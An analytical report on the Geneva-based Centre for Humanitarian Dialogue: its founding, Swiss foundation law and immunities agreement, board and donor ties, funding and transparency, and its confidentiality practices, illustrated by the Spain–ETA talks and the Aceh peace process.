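# The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue: funding, governance and confidentiality

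## What is the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, and who oversees it?

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) is a private foundation in Geneva that mediates armed conflicts and convenes unofficial talks between rival states. It belongs to no government and is not part of the United Nations, though governments are among its main donors. According to its 2025 annual report, *Mitigating War, Pursuing Peace*, HD ran 64 projects in over 40 countries that year with a workforce of 348. A third of the projects dealt with relations between states and another third mainly with conflicts inside one country. The rest involved local peacemaking or themes such as cyber conflict, organised crime and military AI. HD compiles these figures itself and is also the source of most public information about its size and history.

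### Private diplomacy and the three tracks

HD calls its work private diplomacy. This means mediating and carrying messages between states or conflict parties as an organisation that is neither a government nor an intergovernmental body such as the UN. A conflict party is a government, an armed group or any other actor directly engaged in a conflict. Parties use private diplomacy mostly for political reasons. A government that meets an armed group gives it some recognition, which may hurt the government's ministers politically at home. A foundation can meet the same people without conceding anything on anyone's behalf.

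From 2004 to 2007 the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) ran secret talks between the Spanish government and ETA, the Basque armed group. When the talks ended, HD went on advising ETA and its political wing. According to HD's *Strategy 2019-2023* (2018), this work culminated in ETA handing over almost four tonnes of arms and explosives and then disbanding.

A private mediator has no troops, sanctions or aid budget, so it usually needs a larger player to complete its work. David Harland, executive director of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), largely acknowledges this in his foreword to HD's *2024–2027 Global Strategy* (2024), writing that many of HD's contributions were ideas that larger players then took forward.

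Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track I, officials negotiate for their governments. In Track II, the participants are non-officials, such as academics and retired officers, who can suggest ideas without committing anyone to them. Track 1.5 mixes the two groups. HD works across all three. In 2025 it accompanied Lebanon's negotiators in Track I talks with Cyprus over their maritime border, acting as a private adviser. It also brought Chinese and American experts together in Beijing to discuss collisions and flashpoints at sea, which looks like Track II. The Oslo Forum, a yearly retreat that HD hosts with Norway's foreign ministry, comes closer to Track 1.5. Senior government officials made up about a third of its roughly 140 participants, although they come to exchange views rather than settle a dispute. The track doesn't determine whether talks are secret, since officials can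 hold Track I talks in complete secrecy and a Track II group can publish everything it agrees.

### From one project to sixty-four

HD's legal name is Centre Henry Dunant pour le dialogue humanitaire, after the founder of the Red Cross. It may have grown out of the Henry-Dunant Institute in Geneva, though this is an inference from names and dates. *Le dialogue humanitaire par l'Institut Henry-Dunant* (Brugger, Baumgartner and Oswald, October 1997) assessed what should become of the institute, on the hypothesis that it could offer the humanitarian world more in research, communication and dialogue. About a year later, a foundation with "Henry Dunant" and "dialogue humanitaire" in its name entered the commercial register.

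HD gives 1999 as its founding year, but Business Monitor's *Centre Henry Dunant pour le dialogue humanitaire*, a copy of the register entry, lists 13 November 1998 as the day of registration. The foundation probably existed legally before it began work.

HD started with a small team in Geneva and a single project in Aceh, the Indonesian province where separatists were fighting the government. According to its own history, HD was founder-led until 2007 and then spent a few years building proper procedures. From 2012 it moved operations to regional hubs. By late 2018 it had more than 40 project teams and about 200 staff, most of whom worked in the field. It has since turned increasingly to disputes between states.

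In its 2018 strategy, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue gave each regional or thematic director a high level of autonomy, arguing that small teams close to a conflict can move faster than a head office. It accepted that autonomous programmes need stronger accountability than ordinary ones. Oversight therefore depends a good deal on the few bodies above the directors.

### What Swiss law asks of a foundation

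A Swiss foundation is a set of assets that a founder has dedicated to a purpose. It has no owners or members, so nobody can buy it and no annual assembly can vote out its leadership. The founder sets the purpose in the statutes, and the foundation board, the highest governing body, must pursue it.

The statutes of two other Geneva foundations show the usual arrangement. Under the *Statutes* of DCAF, which works on the governance of armies and police, the foundation council holds every power that the statutes and by-laws do not give to another body. The council submits its by-laws to a state supervisor for approval. The *Statutes* (2015) of GCERF, a fund for preventing violent extremism, require an outside audit of the accounts every year and place the foundation under the federal supervisor.

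Spheriq, a directory that republishes data from the Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce, lists HD's external auditor as BDO SA, a large accounting firm, and its supervisor as the Federal Department of Home Affairs. HD's registered purpose, in translation, is to develop a universal, intercultural and multidisciplinary dialogue among all those concerned with humanitarian questions, and to devise and promote lasting solutions to humanitarian problems. It does not mention armed conflict or mediation. Business Monitor reproduces this wording and files HD under social work.

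The auditor checks the accounts. Under Article 84 of the Swiss Civil Code, the supervisor must ensure that a foundation uses its assets for the stated purpose. In practice it reads the annual report, the accounts and the auditor's findings, and it can intervene if a board breaks the law, departs from the statutes or abuses its discretion. It does not substitute its judgement for the board's. Officials at Home Affairs do not decide whether HD was right to open a channel to a particular militia, or whether HD contributed to a ceasefire for which it takes some credit.

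The broad wording of HD's purpose weakens this check further. Almost any meeting HD could want to convene counts as "humanitarian dialogue", so a supervisor who asks whether HD spent its money on that purpose will nearly always have to answer yes. State supervision therefore guards against embezzlement and against a board that pursues unrelated business, but it offers little protection against bad mediation.

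### The agreement with the Swiss government

Unlike most Swiss foundations, HD also has an agreement with Switzerland on its privileges and immunities. Harland and Valentin Zellweger, then head of international law at the foreign ministry, signed it on 3 July 2015. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2022) has put an English translation online, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *List of the organizations with which Switzerland has concluded an agreement* (2024) gives the official text's number in the federal collection of laws as 0.192.120.192.1. The same list includes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the World Economic Forum and Interpeace, another peacebuilding organisation.

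The legal basis is the Host State Act. Article 14, in the text at droit-bilingue.ch's *Host State Act* (2007), allows Switzerland to grant privileges "by way of exception" to an "other international body" that meets four conditions:

- it works closely with intergovernmental organisations or international institutions in Switzerland, or with states, on tasks that would normally be theirs;
- it plays a key role in an important area of international relations;
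- it has wide recognition at the international level;
- the privileges would contribute substantially to its mandate.

HD has to show both that it is well known and that it does states' work for them, which sits a little awkwardly with being a discreet and independent mediator. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Federal Council concludes agreement with Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue* (2015) justified the grant by citing HD's major role in mediating armed conflicts and its work in an area important for Swiss foreign policy. HD announced the news on its website under a headline about recognition as an "international organisation", which overstates it because HD remained a private foundation. The body of the notice uses the Act's term.

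Article 2 of the agreement is the most valuable clause for a mediator. It makes HD's archives inviolable "at all times and wherever they may be", along with all documents and data carriers that belong to HD or are in its possession. In diplomatic law, inviolability means that the Swiss authorities may not search or seize them, or compel anyone to hand them over. HD may still publish or share whatever it likes.

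The protection has limits. HD must cooperate with the Swiss authorities at all times to help the proper administration of justice and prevent abuse of its privileges. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, can still take any measure necessary for the country's security. It must consult HD about protecting HD's interests, but only as quickly as circumstances permit. On its face, this power could extend to the archives. And although the clause covers papers "wherever they may be", the agreement is between HD and Switzerland, so it doesn't bind prosecutors in other countries.

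Article 4 of the Host State Act (LexFind's *Loi sur l'Etat hôte*) leaves the scope of privileges to be settled case by case, and other bodies have negotiated more than HD has. In the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse et le Comité international* (1993), Switzerland recognises the ICRC as a legal person under international law. HD's agreement has no such clause. It also gives HD no immunity from the courts and no protection for its offices. A Swiss court could therefore presumably summon an HD mediator as a witness, although it could not demand the mediator's notes.

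HD's protection is also weaker for digital records. Its text dates from 2015 and mentions only archives, documents and data carriers. In a 2020 protocol, the Swiss Federal Council and the ICRC specified that inviolability covers data in physical or digital form, including databases, because communications technology had advanced. A lawyer could argue that a file on a cloud company's server is still HD's document, but the ICRC evidently preferred not to rely on that kind of argument.

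The rest of the agreement is more routine. HD pays no direct taxes on its income and assets, and no value added tax on purchases in Switzerland for official use. Foreign staff are exempt from the ordinary conditions of admission. If HD and the government disagree about what the agreement means, either can take the dispute to a three-member arbitration court, whose ruling is final. Either side must give two years' notice to end the agreement, so the Swiss government could not immediately withdraw the protection if it objected to one of HD's contacts.

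### The board

HD has no members, so its board answers to nobody inside the organisation. The board sets the strategy, approves the budget and the annual programme of work, and supervises the executive director, who runs HD with a senior management team. It is also responsible for its own composition.

The chair in 2025 was Joanne Liu, a Canadian doctor and former international president of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the vice chair was Markus Ederer, a former German diplomat. The annual report lists 15 names for the year, including one honorary member, the French diplomat Pierre Vimont. Many come from government. Karl Eikenberry was the US ambassador in Kabul, Nobukatsu Kanehara worked in Japan's national security secretariat, and Ine Eriksen Søreide and Margot Wallström were foreign ministers of Norway and Sweden. Others come from business, including André Hoffmann of the pharmaceutical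 company Roche and Christian Mumenthaler, who used to run the reinsurer Swiss Re. Andrienne d'Arenberg came from private banking and consultancy via the World Economic Forum, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Business expert Andrienne d’Arenberg joins HD’s board* (2021).

Mumenthaler, Marc Hermant and Frédéric Vallat joined during 2025. Three others left in the second half of the year: Kyung-wha Kang, a former South Korean foreign minister; Dewi Fortuna Anwar, an Indonesian scholar; and Mohamed Ibn Chambas of Ghana, a former UN envoy.

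The full board meets three times a year. Three committees do the closer work:

- The Operations Committee approves new projects on the board's behalf and reviews the confidential and high-risk ones.
- The Audit and Risk Committee watches over the finances, internal controls and risk management.
- The Nomination, Remuneration and Safeguarding Committee deals with board seats, senior appointments, pay policy and protection from abuse.

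### How a project gets approved

HD's 2018 strategy describes what happens when an HD regional director wants to open talks in a new civil war. HD is the only source for this description.

Before studying the idea, which HD calls an assessment, the director needs approval from the other directors in the senior management team. Headquarters holds the budget for assessments centrally, so the directors compete for the same money. HD expects this competition to make them challenge each other's proposals hard. That is plausible, but directors who must present their own proposals next quarter also have a reason to go easy on one another.

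HD then assesses whether the conflict is ripe for settlement, whether a third party would help, whether other mediators are already there and HD could still add something, and whether it has the people and contacts for the work. In 2018, HD wrote that less than a third of assessments passed all of these filters. That figure is now eight years old, and HD gave no counts behind it.

If the idea survives, HD begins to make contact, build trust and work out what a process might look like. The Operations Committee must formally approve any decision to engage fully. It weighs the plan for reducing each physical, legal, political or moral risk and applies HD's charter, a one-page list of principles. In one example of these risks, Russian authorities arrested Laurent Vinatier, an HD staff member, in Moscow in the summer of 2024 and held him until early 2026. The strategy leaves open how much contact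 with an armed group can take place before the committee votes. Some contact must come first, because the committee could hardly judge a process if nobody had spoken to the parties.

After approval, the team may mediate, host a wider dialogue, advise one side or support another mediator. HD's evaluation staff review projects periodically, and the committee monitors the sensitive ones. Before HD leaves, it is supposed to assess the remaining risks and help local or other structures manage them.

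In 2025 HD launched four scoping studies and approved two new projects. It had 64 projects running, nearly all of them approved in earlier years. A project can meet every criterion when it is approved and no longer be useful three years later, so the committee's continuing review of old projects probably matters more than the initial screening. HD has published much less about how that review works than about the screening.

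### Does the board stand apart from the donors?

Several board members of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) used to work for governments and institutions that fund it. The donor column in this table is based on HD's 2025 annual report, and the board members' careers are public record.

| Board member in 2025 | Earlier office | Donor link in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ine Eriksen Søreide | Foreign minister of Norway | Norway gives core support |
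| Margot Wallström | Foreign minister of Sweden | Sweden gives core support |
| Markus Ederer (vice chair) | State secretary in the German foreign ministry; EU ambassador to Russia | Germany and the EU give significant support |
| Pierre Vimont (honorary) | Senior official in the EU's diplomatic service | The EU gives significant support |

People who have worked for governments that fund the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), including those of Switzerland and the Netherlands, have long sat on its board. Jakob Kellenberger, once Switzerland's top foreign affairs official and later president of the ICRC, was a member until 2021. Herman Schaper, a Dutch ambassador, joined in an earlier round of appointments along with Vimont, according to HD's *HD welcomes four new members to its Foundation Board*. People have also moved from the board into government. Espen Barth Eide, who chaired the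 board in 2021, became Norway's foreign minister again in 2023 and took charge of the ministry that co-hosts the Oslo Forum.

The worry stands even if nobody has behaved badly. Members of the Operations Committee see confidential projects. A former minister on the committee might favour projects that suit their old ministry, or might discuss confidential ones with former colleagues. Fundraising adds to the concern, because HD's 2018 strategy says the board is useful partly for helping to secure political and financial support from its major backers. The same people therefore oversee the organisation and vouch for it to governments they once served. Appearances also matter. HD's strategy acknowledges that it could not keep even minimal trust with extremist groups if they suspected it of serving someone's political agenda, and an armed group that looks up the board will see that several members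 come from Western foreign ministries.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) replies that its board members serve on a "voluntary, unpaid and private basis". They take no instructions from governments and receive no pay that HD could withhold. HD also has a practical reason to want people such as former foreign ministers on its board, because they can get calls returned when a project manager cannot. Two members, Eikenberry from the United States and Kanehara from Japan, come from countries that HD does not name among its main donors for 2025.

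This reply answers part of the worry, because unpaid members have no salary to protect and can more easily confront the executive director. But the concern about donors is about loyalties and information, and lack of pay affects neither. The description "private" is also more convincing for members who have left public life than for those still in it, and Søreide sat throughout 2025 in Norway's parliament, which votes on the aid budget. Kang, Anwar and Chambas, who left the board that year, all came from countries outside HD's list of main backers, so their departures reduced the board's distance from donors.

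A recusal rule would help more than leaving members unpaid. It would require members to leave the room whenever the committee discussed a project funded by their former ministry. The governance pages of HD's annual report contain no such rule and do not show who sits on which committee, so an outsider cannot tell whether the former ministers in the table vote on projects.

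## Who pays for HD, and what do they get to see?

HD received CHF 46.1 million from its donors in 2025. The governments of Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland gave core funding, which is money for the organisation as a whole. HD also names the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Canada and Australia as significant supporters, along with "various private donors". It does not break the total down by donor, so an outsider cannot tell what share the largest donor gave.

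The list changes a little from year to year. New Zealand, for example, was not among the core donors for 2024. HD's web page about donors also names the United Kingdom and the United Nations, which HD does not list among its main supporters for 2025. The page is undated, so these two may have stopped giving or may give less. The City of Geneva contributes in kind by providing HD's headquarters, a lakeside villa.

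### Income since 2005

HD is more than four times as large as it was twenty years ago. SourceWatch's *Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue*, a wiki entry that quotes HD's own figures, puts income for 2005 at just under CHF 10 million, 18% more than the year before. That total excludes CHF 3.1 million for the Geneva Initiative, an unofficial Israeli-Palestinian peace plan. HD passed this money, almost a quarter of what went through its accounts that year, straight to the parties.

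The figures for recent years come from HD's annual reports. *Annual Report 2022* (2023) provides those for 2021 and 2022, *Annual Report 2023* (2024) those for 2023, *HD's impact in 2024* (2025) the 2024 income, and the 2025 report the rest.

| Year | Income (CHF million) | Expenses before financial losses (CHF million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.0 | 45.2 |
| 2022 | 48.0 | 48.1 |
| 2023 | 50.2 | 49.1 |
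| 2024 | 47.2 | about 47 |
| 2025 | 46.1 | 45.2 |

HD's income peaked in 2023 and by 2025 had fallen about 8%, back to its 2021 level. The comparison is slightly rough because HD has since moved exchange-rate gains and losses on its income to a separate line.

HD spends most of its money on people and their travel. In 2022, the last year for which it published a breakdown by type of cost, it spent CHF 22.2 million on staff, CHF 11.8 million on travel and transport and CHF 11.0 million on professional fees. Together these made up 94% of expenses. An organisation with costs like these can postpone few purchases, so it soon has to cut staff or trips when a donor leaves.

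### Why a mediator wants core funding

If a militia commander sends word that he might talk to the government, and that the offer will probably not last a month, HD can use core funding to send someone that week. A project grant requires a proposal, a budget and a donor's approval, and the commander may have changed his mind before HD gets the money.

HD also argues that core funding makes it easier to wait until the parties are ready. A team with a project grant has promised its donor a certain number of meetings, so it has a reason to hold them even when the parties are not ready. Core funding also lets HD keep up its contacts in a "frozen" conflict where there is nothing to report for years, and it pays for work that no single project would cover in full, such as compliance, risk management, fundraising and evaluation.

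All this comes from HD's appeal to donors, and any charity would rather have money without conditions. Still, the argument about timing is a good one. Mediators depend on openings they can't schedule, so a grant cycle suits them badly.

Project funding is nonetheless the larger part of HD's income. HD does not explain why, but the reason is probably that aid ministries divide their budgets by country and theme, and that a minister can defend a named project in the Sahel before parliament more easily than a general subsidy to a discreet foundation in Geneva. In a paper on evaluation, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2017) noted that donors increasingly wanted proof of value for money, which is easier to request for a project than for an organisation.

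HD says only that project funding is "the majority". That could mean 55% or 95%, which would leave HD with very different degrees of freedom in how it spends its money. Interpeace, another peacebuilding organisation, publishes a figure. Its *Financial Overview* reports that unrestricted funding was 7% of the organisation's income in 2025, or USD 1.1 million. HD could publish its own percentage without compromising its discretion, because the figure would not endanger a mediator or a conflict party.

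In return for core funding, HD offers donors "strategic partnerships", with more frequent contact and discussion of its whole portfolio. The governments that attach the fewest conditions to their money therefore have the closest relationship with HD. That may be a sensible bargain, but it means that core funding buys access to HD, though not a particular project. HD does not specify in its public description of the partnerships whether these governments also learn about confidential projects.

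### The two peace funds

Private donors can give through two pooled funds. The HD Peace Fund draws on what HD calls "an exclusive group of private donors" and pays for work on pressing issues and new methods. HD advertises it together with the International Peace Table. The HD Asia Peace Fund is open to "people from all walks of life" who want to support peace in Asia.

HD names no contributors to either fund on its donor page or in the financial pages of its annual reports for 2022 to 2025, and it gives no totals. In the 2022 report, HD listed the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest as its "Global Patron" and his daughter Grace as a board member. His title suggests that he was a private benefactor, although HD did not say whether he had given any money.

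One advantage of pooling is that contributors can't easily claim a particular negotiation as theirs, because HD decides how to spend the money. But anonymity can still hide a conflict of interest. HD mediates disputes over land, water and sea borders, some of which affect mining, fishing or gas. If a contributor had a business interest in such a dispute, neither the public nor the parties could find out from what HD publishes.

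### What donors see and what everyone else sees

HD regularly updates its donors on the progress of projects, while the public gets a summary of the audited accounts. The 2025 summary breaks down operational spending by region and theme but does not give the cost of individual projects. The Middle East and North Africa accounted for 20% of this spending, French-speaking Africa for 16% and humanitarian mediation for 12%. Other areas had smaller shares, including 8% for digital conflict and 4% for the China programme.

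Some of the missing detail is available through the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), a common format in which donors and aid organisations publish their spending and activities. Sweden and the United Kingdom also run public databases of their aid, which readers can compare with a recipient's own IATI entries.

HD has published little data through IATI. According to IATI's *Reporting Org*, a page of statistics on HD's data, HD had published two activities, with budgets for 2019 to 2023 of €19.5 million and £2.4 million. By its own count, HD has run between 60 and 70 projects a year since 2020. Comparing these counts overstates the gap, because one IATI activity can be a large grant that supports many projects. The published budgets for 2021 came to roughly a tenth of HD's income that year.

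The need to protect secret talks only partly explains why the data cover so few countries. The countries listed are the Central African Republic, Myanmar and Nigeria, and HD writes openly about its work in all three. It also writes openly about its work in Senegal, Colombia and the southern Philippines, which are not in the data. HD could add its public projects in those places and leave out the confidential ones.

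### Following one budget to its results

The euro budget in HD's data was €3.85 million a year from 2019 to 2022. In 2023 it was €4.1 million, about 8% of HD's income, and was the only budget listed. IATI's statistics page does not show which government or institution funded it, but HD's underlying file gives a provider code for each of 51 transactions.

Readers can look for what the €4.1 million achieved in HD's narrative for the same year, the *IATI Annual Analytical Progress Overview 2023*. It reports that one of Senegal's separatist factions agreed to disarm, that HD's mediation in Syria led to the release of more than 400 people from arbitrary detention, and that 30 political parties in Thailand signed an election code of conduct. A journalist could check some of these claims, but HD does not link any of them to a grant or a sum of money. The overview covers the whole organisation and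 closely follows the annual report, although it gives the number of projects as "60+" where the annual report has "70+".

HD did better with one of the two activities. It entered indicators with a baseline, a target and an actual value, so readers can compare what a donor paid for with what HD delivered. It entered no such indicators for the other activity.

HD first entered a sterling budget of £3.7 million and later revised it to £2.4 million. The largest reduction was to the 2021 figure, which fell from £1.2 million to about £509,000. The currency suggests a British funder, and the British government lowered its aid target from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income in 2021. Aid cuts may explain the revision, but HD also lowered the budget for 2019, so some of the reduction could be money that HD did not manage to spend.

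### Who evaluates the work?

A donor that wants more than HD's own account can commission an evaluation, though HD has long had doubts about the usual kind. In its 2017 paper, HD argued that ordinary evaluation imposes a neat sequence of steps on a changing conflict, and that compliance reporting draws attention away from what is valuable. It also objected to relying heavily on outside consultants, saying they "may interfere with the mediation process" and take up much of a project team's time.

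The objection is strongest while talks are under way, because a rebel delegate who has agreed to meet one trusted mediator may well leave if a stranger arrives to ask questions. It is weaker once a process has ended, when an evaluator can interview the parties without disrupting negotiations. HD also has a stake in the matter, because outside consultants would be assessing it.

HD's alternative is mainly peer review by colleagues. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Mediation for Peace* (2020) describes peer reviews led by the central evaluation team at key decision points, along with the use of expert mediation advisers and "independent verification" of reported results. In 2025 HD staff ran peer reviews of confidential projects in the Middle East and Asia and of public ones in Burkina Faso and the Philippines. Peer reviewers understand the work and can keep it confidential, but they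 work for the same organisation as the people they review, and it could lose a grant if they judge a large project badly.

HD has posted online at least one evaluation linked to a core donor. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Evaluation* (2024) covers the Innovation Mediation Initiative, on which HD worked with Sida, Sweden's aid agency. In 2025, HD also hosted a meeting of donors and mediators on how to evaluate peacemaking. This gives HD some influence over the standards by which donors will judge it, though donors who have never run a mediation probably need the advice.

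### Can funders steer HD?

HD describes itself as independent and presents core funding as one of the safeguards. Its donor page and the financial pages of its recent annual reports contain no rule on which money it would refuse, what share one donor may provide, or whether a government may pay for talks on a conflict in which it is involved. The closest thing to a rule is HD's charter, which, by HD's account, requires the organisation to put the interests of a peace process above all other considerations. That would rule out money that damaged a process, but HD alone decides whether money would do so.

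Donors can largely choose which conflicts HD works on without giving it orders, by deciding which projects to fund. If HD has ten ideas for projects and European ministries offer money for four of them, HD will probably pursue those four. Its staff may then learn to propose the kind of project that finds a funder.

HD's spending fits this account, but a mediator that cared only about the number of victims might divide its budget in much the same way. More than a third of HD's spending in 2025 went to the Middle East, North Africa and French-speaking Africa. European governments worry about migration and jihadist violence in these regions, which also contain Syria, Yemen, Libya and the Sahel. HD says it has worked on at least 70% of the world's most violent conflicts over five years, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a single adviser and a full mediation team both count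 as working on a conflict. A list of the projects that HD wanted to run and could not fund would be better evidence.

Conflict parties can look up both HD's donors and its board. All seven core donors of 2025 have imposed sanctions on Russia, and four (Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden) belong to NATO. HD carries messages between Moscow and Kyiv and convenes Chinese and American experts, so Russian or Chinese officials have reason to ask whether it promotes its donors' views, even if its mediators are fair. These officials keep meeting HD, which suggests that they find it useful anyway. That is some evidence of HD's independence, but a government may also use a channel to reach the other side's backers.

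HD's thin reserves make it harder to turn money down. At the end of 2023, its foundation capital and funds were CHF 6.9 million, enough for about seven weeks of spending. HD could refuse a small grant on principle, but refusing money from one of its largest donors would probably mean closing projects within the year.

### The aid cuts

This dependence exposes HD to the aid cuts of 2025 and 2026. MSF's *Trends in Global Humanitarian Financing* (2025) reports that 15 of the 20 main donors had already reduced their humanitarian funding in 2024, and that public funding could fall to between 34% and 45% below its 2023 level. *The funding story of 2025*, by the humanitarian research network ALNAP, describes the 10% fall in 2024 as partly a return to normal after the pandemic and several large emergencies, but adds that some key donors had signalled longer-term reductions.

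These figures cover food, shelter and medical relief, and mediation is a tiny item by comparison. HD's income fell by much less, probably in part because the United States, whose withdrawal caused much of the decline elsewhere, is not among the main donors HD names. HD ended 2025 with an operating surplus of almost CHF 1 million before currency losses. It is more exposed to Europe, since most of its core donors are European. In its report for 2024, HD warned of reduced European aid budgets as well as the US withdrawal.

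A drop in available funding could increase or reduce HD's independence. Governments that cut aid may drop general subsidies first and keep the projects closest to their own interests, which would leave HD with less freedom in how it spends a similar budget. But New Zealand became a core donor in 2025, which shows that HD can still find a government willing to give money without tying it to a project.

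HD's published accounts make it difficult to see which way this is going. HD recently changed its accounting policy and no longer includes on its balance sheet money that donors have pledged for future years but not yet paid. The balance sheet total has fallen from CHF 40 million at the end of 2023 to below CHF 28 million, and the new policy probably explains much of the drop. The change may well be prudent, since a government that is cutting aid can withdraw a pledge, but the published accounts no longer show how much donors have promised HD for 2026 and beyond.

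## How does HD's confidentiality work, and what does it cost?

*The HD Charter* commits HD's representatives to "strict confidentiality" in their dealings with conflict parties, but only "when so requested" by a party. The charter does not specify how long the duty lasts, who can lift it, or what happens if one side wants secrecy and the other doesn't.

HD sets the limits of confidentiality case by case. *The HD Way* (2023), HD's short statement of its methods, tells staff to work out those limits with the parties and to be frank about the risks. Their guiding question is "Who needs to know what and when?" Total secrecy is rare, according to the document, because HD has to cooperate with other organisations even on its most confidential work.

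The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) prefers to keep quiet even when nobody has asked for secrecy. In its 2018 strategy, HD made discretion its "default mode", partly because it was growing and feared that large public projects would attract attention. HD can relax this policy whenever it likes, because it hasn't promised to keep it.

A party that asks for confidentiality may not get an absolute guarantee. Hugo Slim's *A guide to mediation* (2007), first written for HD's own staff, normally requires a mediator to get a party's informed consent before passing on what it has said. In exceptional circumstances, however, it allows a mediator to share "process-critical" information without consent. This is information that could determine whether the talks succeed or fail, or that concerns a major violation of international law or human rights. Neither the charter nor *The HD Way* mentions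 such an exception. If HD's mediators still follow Slim's guidance, they should explain the exception to a party before it tells them anything in confidence.

Confidentiality can cover the existence of a process, the people in it, or what they discuss. HD's 2025 annual report contains several combinations:

| HD's work in 2025 | Does HD disclose that it exists? | Does HD name the participants? | What does HD disclose about the content? |
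|---|---|---|---|
| Talks between Lebanon and Cyprus | Yes | The two governments | The agreement, but not HD's advice in detail |
| Meetings on Yemen in Geneva, Oslo and Muscat | Yes | No | The general topic |
| Work on Moldova and Transnistria | Yes | No | Only the aim of reducing tensions and finding a settlement |
| Confidential projects in the Middle East and Asia | Only the region | No | Nothing |

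### The argument for secrecy

The argument for confidentiality starts from the political damage that talking to an enemy can do. Teresa Whitfield (2015), who advised HD from 2008 to 2014, writes in *The Basque Conflict and ETA* that democratic governments usually have to begin talks with designated terrorists in secret or through third parties. Spanish governments insisted they would not negotiate with terrorists, yet all of them before 2012 held some form of talks with ETA. An open meeting would have suggested that ETA was a party to a political conflict and not just a criminal gang. It would also have appalled many relatives of the people ETA had killed.

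Legal risk is sometimes another reason for secrecy. The United States and the European Union listed ETA as a terrorist organisation, and Slim acknowledges that contact with "pariahs" can mean breaking a law. He advises mediators to get "an unofficial blessing of some kind" first. In 2014, ETA released a video of two international verifiers inspecting its weapons, and Spain's anti-terrorism court summoned the verifiers. But legal risk is an awkward reason for secrecy, because the public has to trust a private organisation to judge when peace justifies a legally doubtful meeting.

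Negotiators also need to make offers that they can take back. If a minister publicly offers to release prisoners, the other side will treat that as the minimum and the minister's opponents will call it surrender. In the autumn of 2006, three Basque parties met confidentially at the Jesuit sanctuary of Loyola. They drafted proposals that recognised the Basques as a "nation" and accepted that democratic decisions about their future could include independence. According to Whitfield, the proposals went further towards Basque nationalist demands than anything before them. The Basque Socialists, whose allies governed Spain, could hardly have floated such a text in public.

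The reasons for confidentiality are strongest at the start of talks. Once there is an agreement, the people who have to live with it need to know what it contains. The argument for confidentiality also depends on the talks staying secret, because a leak reveals both the talks and the government's attempt to hide them.

### Spain and ETA

The sources give different dates for the start of HD's work with ETA. Whitfield writes that HD made contact in late 2003. HD's 2018 announcement, *HD announces ETA’s official final declaration that it has disbanded forever*, dates its involvement to 2004, when the Spanish government and ETA asked it to initiate talks. *El desarme* (2018), a book on ETA's disarmament, describes HD as the organisation the two sides had agreed on in 2005. These could be successive steps in the same process.

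In May 2005 Spain's prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, won parliament's approval in principle for dialogue with ETA, but the meetings themselves were secret. They began that month in Geneva and Oslo, where HD facilitated talks between Jesús Eguiguren, the president of the Basque Socialists, and representatives of ETA.

ETA announced a permanent ceasefire in March 2006. That week The Independent reported that the ceasefire followed years of secret contacts and named Eguiguren and the ETA leader Josu Ternera as key figures. Leaks and rumours continued after that. The opposition Popular Party and some victims' organisations led demonstrations against the talks, and critics called Zapatero a traitor to ETA's victims.

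Secrecy may also have made the talks harder. The ceasefire depended on confidential "guarantees", and during 2006 it became clear that the two sides understood them quite differently. Parties can also disagree about a published text, but outsiders can then judge who is departing from it. Whitfield also cites other difficulties, including court action against ETA and its political allies and the arrest of ETA commanders who had supported negotiations.

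On 30 December 2006 ETA bombed Madrid's Barajas airport and killed two people. The government declared the process finished, but it kept in touch with ETA through HD, and the two sides met again in May 2007. Representatives of Sinn Féin, Norway and the United Kingdom also attended. The talks broke down on 22 May, and ETA ended its ceasefire two weeks later. For almost five months, Spaniards had reason to believe, wrongly, that contact had stopped. A defender of secrecy would argue that the hidden channel gave both sides one more chance to prevent further killing.

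HD's promise of confidentiality bound its staff, but it could not stop participants from describing the ETA talks. Much of the detail came from one negotiator, Eguiguren, who was Rodríguez Aizpeolea's main source for *ETA. Las claves de la paz*. The book gives the dates of the meetings, who attended and how each one worked. Whitfield's book on the process followed in 2014. In May 2018 HD held a public ceremony in Geneva to confirm that it had received ETA's final declaration, and described its own role since 2004.

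Another secret understanding preceded the end of ETA's violence in October 2011. International facilitators carried messages that led to a road map of steps for ETA and the Spanish government. The Popular Party won the general election that November. Because the previous government had never acknowledged the road map, the new one could easily ignore it, and it took almost none of the steps that ETA had expected.

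### Aceh: an agreement in public view

HD's first project produced a public agreement. The Free Aceh Movement (GAM) had been fighting for independence from Indonesia since 1976. HD arrived in late 1999, and in May 2000 the government and GAM agreed to a "humanitarian pause" to let aid through and build confidence. Some in the army and parliament complained that GAM used the pause to recruit and raise money. It collapsed in 2001.

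HD resumed its efforts and spent much of 2002 shuttling between the parties and faxing them drafts. These talks were private, but in November HD announced that a deal was close. The parties signed the Cessation of Hostilities Agreement at a ceremony in Geneva on 9 December. The agreement provided for a ceasefire and demilitarisation, followed by an "all-inclusive dialogue" on autonomy and then provincial elections. A committee of Indonesian officers, GAM members and foreign monitors was to investigate violations.

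Publicity caused some of the trouble that followed. The ceremonies to inaugurate demilitarised "peace zones" tended to turn into independence rallies, which generals and nationalist politicians followed in the media. The two sides also disagreed about an existing autonomy law, which the government regarded as its final offer and GAM accepted only as a starting point. In February 2003 the army's representatives rejected two findings against the government, and GAM then vetoed action on a case against its own side. Mobs attacked the monitors' offices in March. Last-minute talks in Tokyo failed on 18 May, and Indonesia imposed martial law the next day.

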